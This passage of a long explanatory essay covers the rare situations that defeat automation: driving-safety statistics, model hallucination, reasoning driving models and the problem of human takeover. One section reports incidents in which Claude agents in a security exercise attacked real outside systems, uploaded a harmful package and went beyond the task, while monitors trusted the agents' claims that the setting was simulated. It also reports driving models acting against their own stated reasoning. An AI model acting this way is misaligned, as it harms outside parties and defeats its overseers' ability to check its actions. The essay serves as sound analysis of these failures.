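| The rate is lower than the human rate (if it is truly 20% lower) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true death rate were only 5% below the human one, the developer would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

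Waymo reported in 2026 that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as far as the imaginary fleet. By the end of June they had driven 271.3 million miles, which is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes but only about a fortieth of 11 billion. At 4 million miles a week, driving the rest would take more than 50 years.

Far fewer miles are needed if the cars are much safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a company whose cars had half the death rate of human driving would need roughly 1.1 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in about four more years at that pace.

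But older miles may be weak evidence of current safety. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, calls the RAND study dated and notes that every software update and every change in the environment potentially invalidates earlier experience. Over four years, a company might replace most of the software whose safety it was trying to demonstrate.

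### Birthdays and country capitals

Turing's estimate also helps explain why language models, the programs behind chatbots, confidently state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can learn the date only by reading it. Kalai and colleagues consider a base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate text. To imitate well, the model must mention birthdays about as often as people do, including the birthdays of people it has never read about. It can only guess those, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. The share of such cases is called the missing mass. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training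 data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

More exactly, they proved that for arbitrary facts of this sort, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and is usually small in a base model. With 364 wrong dates per birthday and a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract only about half a percentage point.

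Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could still avoid errors by answering a fixed set of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The missing mass would then determine how often the program has to decline. The equivalent for a driverless car is to slow down, stop or call a person.

The result also doesn't apply to anything with a pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training data repeat them many times, and that recurring regularities such as grammar don't cause these unavoidable errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the underlying distinction, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala drew earlier, between arbitrary facts, which a model must observe, and systematic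 facts, whose truth follows from rules.

Much of the dispute about driving is about this distinction. A rare situation on the road may be like a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out, or like a new sentence, which any fluent reader can understand.

### A world that keeps adding new kinds

Turing's estimate assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones, but the world changes. Koopman lists local examples such as the chaos on the first day of school, detours around long-running bridge repairs, and chairs left in the street to reserve parking spaces. Driverless cars are themselves new, and Waymo (2023) observed that sharing the road with empty cars is new to many people.

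New kinds of event keep appearing, so the missing mass never falls to zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the kinds that first appear in any given month make up 0.1% of all odd events from then on, and that a developer needs two months to notice a new kind, gather examples and retrain the cars. Then at any moment about 0.2% of odd events are of kinds the cars haven't learned, however many years of old recordings the developer owns. That is about 30 times the missing mass of the large fleet in the 1/k² example. A large fleet helps because it meets each new kind sooner, but the developer still has to keep collecting data indefinitely.

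Moving into a new city has a similar effect, because each city has its own customs and road layouts. The evidence here partly favours the optimists. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's team for expansion into new cities, told the newspaper that software developed in one place increasingly works in the next without retraining. If he is right, new cities add fewer situations that affect the driving than Koopman's list might suggest.

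### How new is a new kind?

Supporters of scale can object that all these calculations treat each new kind as completely unlike the old ones. In the log of 20 events, the mattress and the horse were separate kinds, each seen once. Grouping them as "large obstacle in the lane" would give one kind seen twice, and the estimated missing mass would drop from 10% to zero. No two scenes are identical, so sorting them finely enough would raise the estimate to 100%, even though people routinely drive through scenes that differ from any they have seen before.

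Situations are best sorted by the response they need. That can be hard, as Koopman's two stop signs show, because the scenes look almost the same but need different responses. Still, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) accepts that nobody can anticipate every rare case, but adds that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if developers never saw it.

*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a traffic scene can be rare but trivial to predict, or common but extremely hazardous. Its training method accounts for how hard a vehicle's path is to predict, how close the vehicle is to a collision and how complicated its movements are. On the hardest 1% of cases in public datasets, the method reduced prediction errors by up to 28.8% compared with leading alternatives. Better training can therefore improve performance on rare cases without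 a larger fleet, although predicting another vehicle's path is only one part of driving.

A car may also be able to cope with a situation it does not understand. Waymo said that its cars slow down or stop in some novel situations if that seems safest. It added that in the vast majority of events where the cars stop or would once have stopped, they now resolve the situation without assistance.

Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, and slowed down because something about it felt risky. Then he realised that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have snagged the leash and dragged the dog down the road. Slowing down helped before he understood the situation, but he did it only because he noticed that something was odd. He doubts that driverless cars can reliably notice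 when something is odd.

Stopping can itself cause harm, as when stalled Waymo cars held up some drivers for more than three hours after San Francisco's fireworks in July 2026. A car that could work out a suitable response to something new would need to stop less often. Trujillo said Waymo wants its technology to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before", and some developers hope that models that can reason will make this possible.

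## The view that reasoning models can handle what nobody foresaw

A driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down in case a child is running after it, even if they have never seen this happen. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, want driverless cars to draw the same kind of inference. They accept that rare situations never run out, but think they can still be managed. In their view the answer lies "not in accumulating more data" but in reasoning from general knowledge when there is no precedent.

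Proponents of this view argue that a system that matches new scenes to old ones becomes unreliable when the rules change or instructions conflict, because those cases require logical inference. The chip maker NVIDIA makes a similar argument when promoting its own driving models, saying that rare events require a car to "reason about cause and effect".

### An officer, a green light and a map

The survey's main example is a temporary construction zone where the light is green but a traffic officer signals the car to stop. Yu and colleagues rank an officer above a traffic signal and a signal above the car's map, so the car stops. By the same ranking, the car would go if the officer waved it through a red light, and it would obey a temporary signal where the map shows none.

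But they call this ranking "known", and a programmer could write it into the car as a rule. The conflict between officer and signal would then be a foreseen situation, and the car would only have to look up which takes priority.

The ranking doesn't help with people it leaves out, such as a driver directing traffic around their own crashed car or a road worker raising a hand to greet a colleague. Knowing why officers outrank signals does help. An officer can see what is happening at the junction, while a signal follows a programme set in advance. The driver at the crash can see the road too, so an automated car should probably take notice of their gestures, but the road worker isn't addressing the car. People work this out in a moment without having learned a rule for it, and supporters hope that models trained on huge amounts of text and images can do the same.

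### From camera images to a path

The usual tool is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images, writes text and produces movements. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA built for driving. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives two seconds of images from two forward cameras, along with the car's own recent movement.
2. An encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, the units in which a language model processes words.
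3. The language model writes a short explanation, one token at a time. It might write that the car is nudging to the right because construction barriers block part of the lane.
4. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them, in five to ten rounds, into a path that fits the images and the explanation. The path consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second, which set the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns.

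The model learned to write explanations by training on 700,000 video segments, each with a label linking a driving decision to its causes. The labellers, human or automatic, could name any cause but had to choose decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list of seven for speed and another of eight for steering.

This is a sensible way to deal with novelty because a car can do only a few things, so an unforeseen situation may still call for a response that somebody anticipated. But neither list includes reversing, which Yu and colleagues mention as a way to yield on a narrow road.

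A longer explanation needs more computing power at the moment of decision, because the model must run again for every token. On a high-end graphics card, a decision took 29 milliseconds without an explanation and 99 milliseconds with a 40-token explanation. At that rate, 500 tokens, enough to compare several options, would take about 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 12 metres. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that future models reason at length only in ambiguous or dangerous scenes, which assumes that the car can identify those scenes.

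Developers can also spend the computing power on a larger model. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and accepts images from up to seven cameras. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, its average path error was 0.911 metres, against 0.916 for the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. It scored somewhat better in simulation, 1.50 against 1.37, but the margins of error overlap. NVIDIA suggests using it mainly to train models small enough to run in a car.

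### What the explanations add

*Alpamayo-R1* compares versions of the model trained with and without explanations. In open-loop tests, training with explanations reduced the path error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and 12% in difficult ones, as supporters would expect. In a simulator, the car left the road in 11% of 75 difficult 20-second scenarios, down from 17% without explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but that difference means very little with only 75 scenarios. The simulator also replayed the other road users' recorded movements regardless of what the car did.

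In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of training a model on explanations from the benefit of having it write them while driving. They collected 20,000 clips of unusual driving situations from four American cities. An AI model picked out promising clips from a test fleet's logs, and human experts kept only those in which something unusual changed how the car had to drive. The labels covered where things were, why the driver acted as they did, and the risks of acting differently.

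The researchers then trained several copies of one driving model on the same clips, changing only the labels. The copy trained on recorded paths alone scored 64.98 out of 100 for its planned paths. The copy trained with all three kinds of explanation scored 73.09, and its average path error was 1.56 metres, down from 1.94. None of these copies wrote anything while driving. A version trained to write out its decisions first scored 70.23 and took 8.5 times as long as an equivalent version that wrote nothing, which scored 70.91.

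The explanations were useful for training, but writing them out when making decisions gained nothing. This weakens the claim that reasoning can replace data, because labelled explanations are themselves data, and they are expensive to produce. Human experts had to check the labels that AI models proposed, and before any corrections they agreed with only 76% of the labels about alternative actions.

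Models relying on general knowledge alone judged risk poorly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without special training, correctly answered 38% of the multiple-choice questions about alternative actions. An open model with 9 billion parameters improved from 47% to 83% after training on the clips. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to a fifth of the training clips, the driving score dropped from 73.09 to 68.12, though the model also had fewer clips overall. This suggests that a reasoning model still benefits from training on many roadworks clips.

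These tests were open-loop and covered five seconds at a time. Half of the score for a safe path depended on how closely it matched the human driver's, so an unusual but good solution would have lost points.

### Paths that contradict the explanation

Supporters also value written reasoning because it lets people check why a car acted as it did. This check works only if the car acts on what the model wrote. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested this on KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 unusual scenarios that they recorded over two years, including accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour.

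Each scenario comes with an instruction, such as to overtake a truck, and several reference paths. A planned path scores 10 if it resembles the expert driver's and 7 if it follows the right route at the wrong speed. It scores 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it crashes, with deductions for uncomfortable driving. A separate program extracts the steering and acceleration described in the model's reasoning and compares them with the planned path.

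In one example, a model writes that the right side of its lane is closed, so it will slow down and steer slightly left, but then it plans a path straight ahead at the same speed. Across ten models, the path contradicted at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenarios.

This standard is strict because all four actions the program compared in each scenario had to match. If each action matched 75% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in only 32% of scenarios. Individual actions matched between 50% and 77% of the time, which is still poor for an explanation meant to account for what the car does.

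Wagner and colleagues also removed the reasoning from four driving models, and separately used a simple model of a car's motion to carry out the actions that each model had stated:

| Driving model | Score | Score without reasoning | Score when carrying out the stated actions | Scenarios in which all actions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 29% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 | 39% |
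| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 | 14% |

For eight of the ten models, the actions stated in their reasoning scored higher than the ones they took. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, which drove best and rarely did what they wrote. The comparison is a little unfair to their reasoning, because the simple motion model that carried out the stated actions loses detail. Even the expert driver's actions scored only 5.93 when this model carried them out.

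NVIDIA knew that a model's driving may not match its explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that rewarding the model only for good explanations raised their grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but made the driving match them less often. Adding a reward for consistency raised the match score to 0.85, compared with 0.62 before either reward. The later Alpamayo models still did badly on the stricter test with unfamiliar scenes.

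The study also contains the best evidence in favour of reasoning models. Three driving models without reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52, while three general-purpose models with no special training in driving (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored between 3.57 and 4.18. Broad training seems to give these models a better grasp of unfamiliar scenes. Their written reasoning probably isn't the cause, since removing the reasoning from the driving models made so little difference and replacing the Alpamayo models' reasoning with nonsense did only moderate damage. But a car would get an average near 4 for driving reasonably while ignoring its instructions, and these tests were open-loop too.

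### Reasoning out of a deadlock

When a self-driving car has stopped because every option looks unsafe, its software has more time to choose an action than it would in moving traffic. Today the car would typically request help from a remote worker. In *Patronus*, Pal (2026) used the reasoning model Alpamayo 1.5 instead.

In Pal's system, a conventional program drives the car. Twenty times a second it prepares up to six options, such as keeping to the lane or moving slightly left, and rules out those that would bring the car too close to something. Alpamayo chooses among the rest. If the car is stuck for ten seconds and no option remains, the program prompts Alpamayo for an escape plan of up to ten simple commands and carries it out at 3.4 miles per hour. Emergency braking stays on regardless of the plan.

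Over about 33 minutes of simulated driving, the car asked for an escape plan eight times. It received one it could carry out in three cases and got stuck waiting in the other five. The car spent 23% of the driving time waiting for plans. Most of the causes Pal identified had little to do with reasoning. For example, the program cut off long requests after 1,200 characters, which removed the list of commands Alpamayo was supposed to use.

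The delays were long as well. The table shows how far a car would travel at 30 miles per hour while waiting for each decision, though the systems ran on different hardware:

| System | Time per decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1*, no explanation | 0.03 seconds | 0.4 metres |
| *Alpamayo-R1*, 40-token explanation | 0.10 seconds | 1.3 metres |
| Huang and colleagues, no explanation | 0.20 seconds | 2.7 metres |
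| Huang and colleagues, written explanation | 1.7 seconds | 23 metres |
| Pal, typical request to Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 seconds | 146 metres |

Eleven seconds is acceptable for a car that is already blocked, and faster hardware would shorten the wait. Three usable plans out of eight show that a model can sometimes take over the remote worker's job, but the simulation made that job easier by giving the conventional program the exact position of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, including any hidden behind trucks. Pal doesn't report whether the three plans actually got the car past the obstruction.

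### Software agents that kept going

A reasoning model has much more time when it works in software. An agent, a model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading the results, can consider each step at length because the computer will usually wait for the next command. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes seven runs in which its Claude models each worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours with no person stepping in.

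The runs were security exercises in which each model had to break into a machine on what was supposed to be a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Nobody prescribed a method, so the model had to explore the network, choose an approach and work around whatever went wrong. The number of hours is a better measure of how long an agent can keep finding something to do next than of how hard the task was. In one run the model also looked for means of payment, opened an account and published software, none of which the exercise called for.

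It was also real. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises had left them connected. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The situation was unforeseen in this report's sense, because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds.

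Anthropic first said in July that the models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that this explanation was too generous, because the models had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It was capable of recognising the situation, since fresh copies shown the same evidence one piece at a time were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers restarted the run from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

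In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that the company it was targeting was real, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model decided it had reached a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found it couldn't, and broke into outside systems.

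Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no others as severe. The models were running without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

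### Acting instead of stopping

MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when given a bacterium outside its knowledge base, and a driverless car generally stops when it is uncertain. But a general-purpose agent nearly always has a next step available, so it can keep going even when it is wrong about its situation.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the agent is right and how much damage it does when it is wrong. Suppose that stopping costs one unit of harm, and that a wrong action costs h units on average. If the system handles a share s of unforeseen situations correctly, acting costs (1 − s) × h per situation, so it is better than stopping only if

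s > 1 − 1/h

If a mistake is ten times as bad as a stop, the system has to be right more than 90% of the time, and if a mistake is a thousand times as bad, it has to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Greater competence raises s, and the general-purpose models' scores on unfamiliar traffic suggest it already has. But it can also raise h. A weaker model in Anthropic's exercise would probably have failed to open the account, and then no outside system would have installed anything. General competence therefore shrinks the set of unforeseen situations but makes some of the remaining mistakes worse.

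Designers can limit h separately. Pal did so by keeping escape plans slow and leaving the emergency brake on. h is also limited when a car is blocked by a parked truck, because the car can creep forward and stop again, which makes this a good situation for trying out reasoning. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both settings need protection that works even when the model's reasoning is wrong.

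Reading that reasoning is a weaker protection. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that review what a model wrote, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. A person supervising the agent from the same text might have believed it too.

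## The view that automating routine cases makes the human's remaining job harder

Someone who supervises a software agent by reading its output may see hours of competent work before anything goes wrong. By then, the supervisor knows less about the situation than if they had done the work themselves. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were warning long before such agents existed that automating the easy part of a job can make the rest harder.

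*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this view. It covers industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which a machine normally runs things and a person takes over when something goes wrong. The main irony Bainbridge describes is that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the human operator may be.

### What the designer leaves to the operator

Bainbridge imagines a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to get rid of them. The designer automates every task that can be specified. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

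Taking over from a machine requires skill that fades without use. When an experienced operator moves a plant from one output level to another, the output changes smoothly after a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. An expert who has spent years watching a machine control the plant may handle it like a beginner.

The operator also has to understand how the plant behaves. People learn this by trying things and seeing what happens, and they forget it if they don't use it. In 1983 some people were already concerned that automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, because the next generation would never get that practice.

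Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over in a hurry can't do that. The machine has usually failed because something unusual is happening, so taking over requires more skill than normal, even though the operator's skills have declined.

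Monitoring the machine is also difficult. When a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person assigned to check those decisions can only judge whether they look acceptable. A good automatic controller may also hide a fault until it can no longer compensate for it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises human factors researchers for treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the field's solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

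### One error every fifty days

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of a system's decisions a day. The better the system gets, the less often the reviewer sees it make a mistake:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Time between errors | Errors in a year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Half a day | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 days | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 days | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 days | One every two years |

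Bainbridge cites research by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A reviewer who opens a new case every two or three minutes has more to do, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But a busy person can still be inattentive. Plant managers used to make operators write down instrument readings to keep them alert, and the operators could do so without noticing what the numbers were.

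The effect on safety depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. In a hypothetical example, a system is wrong once in 100 decisions and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so one decision in 1,000 goes out wrong. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 and the reviewer, now bored, catches only 30%, about one decision in 14,000 goes out wrong.

That is still 14 times better than before. But the company may wrongly assume that the reviewer still catches 90%, and so expect only one error in 100,000. The true rate is seven times as high, and the company would struggle to find out, because five errors a year are too few to measure how many the reviewer misses.

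### Drivers who have to take back control

Human factors researchers call a person's grasp of what is happening around them situation awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, varied how much control people kept, and then made the system fail. Lower awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had gone from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them. If so, telling supervisors to pay more attention would only partly solve the problem.

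Many researchers have since timed drivers as they take over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, describes an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 620 metres in 19.79. The time varies with the driver's age and activity, the traffic, the urgency and the kind of warning.

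These times mostly measure how soon a driver acts, but driving well again takes longer. Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver who has been relying on a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to get it back under control, and up to 40 before it is fully stable.

Some cars give drivers much less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that exceeded the limits of their steering systems. One car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. A driver who needed 2.72 seconds to take over would have been about two seconds too late. By contrast, the simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of drivers woken from sleep, gave 30 seconds' warning and then stopped by itself.

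### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected.

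In one sense, the designers had foreseen the situation. Their planned response was to hand the aircraft to the pilots, who had a written procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilots mainly needed to keep the nose and the engine power about where they had been. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

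The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the pilots never recognised the stall. The automation made it harder to recognise. When the measured speed became extremely low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and couldn't make sense of the situation either. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, and everyone aboard died.

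The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually at high altitude or to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. They had to take over suddenly, at night, with misleading instruments and without having practised the skill they needed, much as Bainbridge had described 26 years earlier. However, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way and flown on safely, so a sudden handover doesn't always lead to an accident.

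### Endoscopists without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who get used to this help become worse at finding adenomas without it.

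The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined on days without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

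Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. This over-reliance is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite good reason to doubt it.

But the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. One of the study's results makes this explanation more plausible. On days with AI in the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before, even though a meta-analysis the study cites found that AI normally raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors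 had become worse even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Two other studies found no decline. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was:

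| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The difference between "before" and "after" was not statistically significant for either group. A moderate loss of skill is still possible, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a drop of about 5 points. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

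Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre where half the rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept finding them at a high rate. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system.

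Based on the three studies, a large, general loss of skill seems unlikely, at least over a few months or years. But the doctors in these studies still perform every procedure themselves, so they get far more practice than an operator who only watches.

### One pilot awake during cruise

Some aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on a pilot survey, interviews with manufacturers, earlier research, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. For the experiments, they assumed that the resting pilot would be away for 150 minutes.

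The cruise suits automation better than any other part of a flight, but this was part of the problem, because the lone pilot would usually have little to do. In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

A second pilot also notices when the first is ill. In an older experiment that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's subtle, simulated incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation as well as a colleague can. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but they might arrive too late, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

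Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a two-person crew. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, about eight times as long as the crew of Air France 447 had between the handover and the crash. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask. Designers could require pilots to be fully awake before making decisions, but most participants found it hard to follow such a rule when something was going wrong.

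The lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated failure, a pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned.

In one of the more favourable results, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit by then. Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than saying that flying with one pilot is less safe, especially since the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot.

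EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. It now plans to concentrate on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, and to consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial there. This lets the agency test the technology that would replace the second pilot while that pilot is still in the cockpit.

### Is human judgement a structural requirement?

Better equipment could remove the regulator's objection. Li, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that one human role will remain however good the equipment becomes. They call human judgement a structural requirement of any autonomous system that serves human purposes.

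They begin with a short proof. If two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For example, a real and an invented reference can look equally convincing in a bibliography, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. The monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident had a similar weakness, because they relied on the model's own account of where it was.

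The proof is sound, but it shows only that some information must come from outside, not that a person must supply it. A program can search the literature, and a second camera or a message from the power company might settle whether a traffic signal is really dead. Li and colleagues accept this and agree that machines can take over routine checks, but they reserve for people the authority to set and change a system's goals. People hold that authority almost by definition when a system is defined as serving human purposes. A company could meet this requirement by having managers approve the goals in advance, with no human in the loop when the system acts.

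Their formula for how often to check a long task has more practical consequences. If each step is correct with probability p, given that all earlier steps were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this above a target τ, the longest permissible gap between checks is

L = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down

With a target of 50%, the gap between checks is 13 steps if p is 95%, 68 if p is 99% and 692 if p is 99.9%. This partly addresses the reviewer's boredom, because up to about half of the checks will find an error however good the system is, but at 99.9% the reviewer has to search 692 steps for it instead of 13.

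The result also depends heavily on how good the checker is. Li and colleagues give the example of a 100-step task with p at 95% and eight checks, each of which corrects an error with 99% probability. The chance that any check leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. By the same formula, that limit rises to 33% if the checker corrects 90% of errors, and to 72% if it corrects 70%. They acknowledge that human checks can fail, and cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two did better alone. So even where a system needs an outside check, a person may not be the best choice to do it.

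### Removing, training or consulting the person

The most direct reply is to remove the person entirely wherever the machine can cope alone. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown for processes that operators can stop easily and cheaply. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

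This reply has the best evidence. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel who could lose concentration, and they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But a Waymo car can stop at the side of the road and ask a remote worker for help, whereas an airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying.

Where a person has to remain, employers can train them for rare events. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

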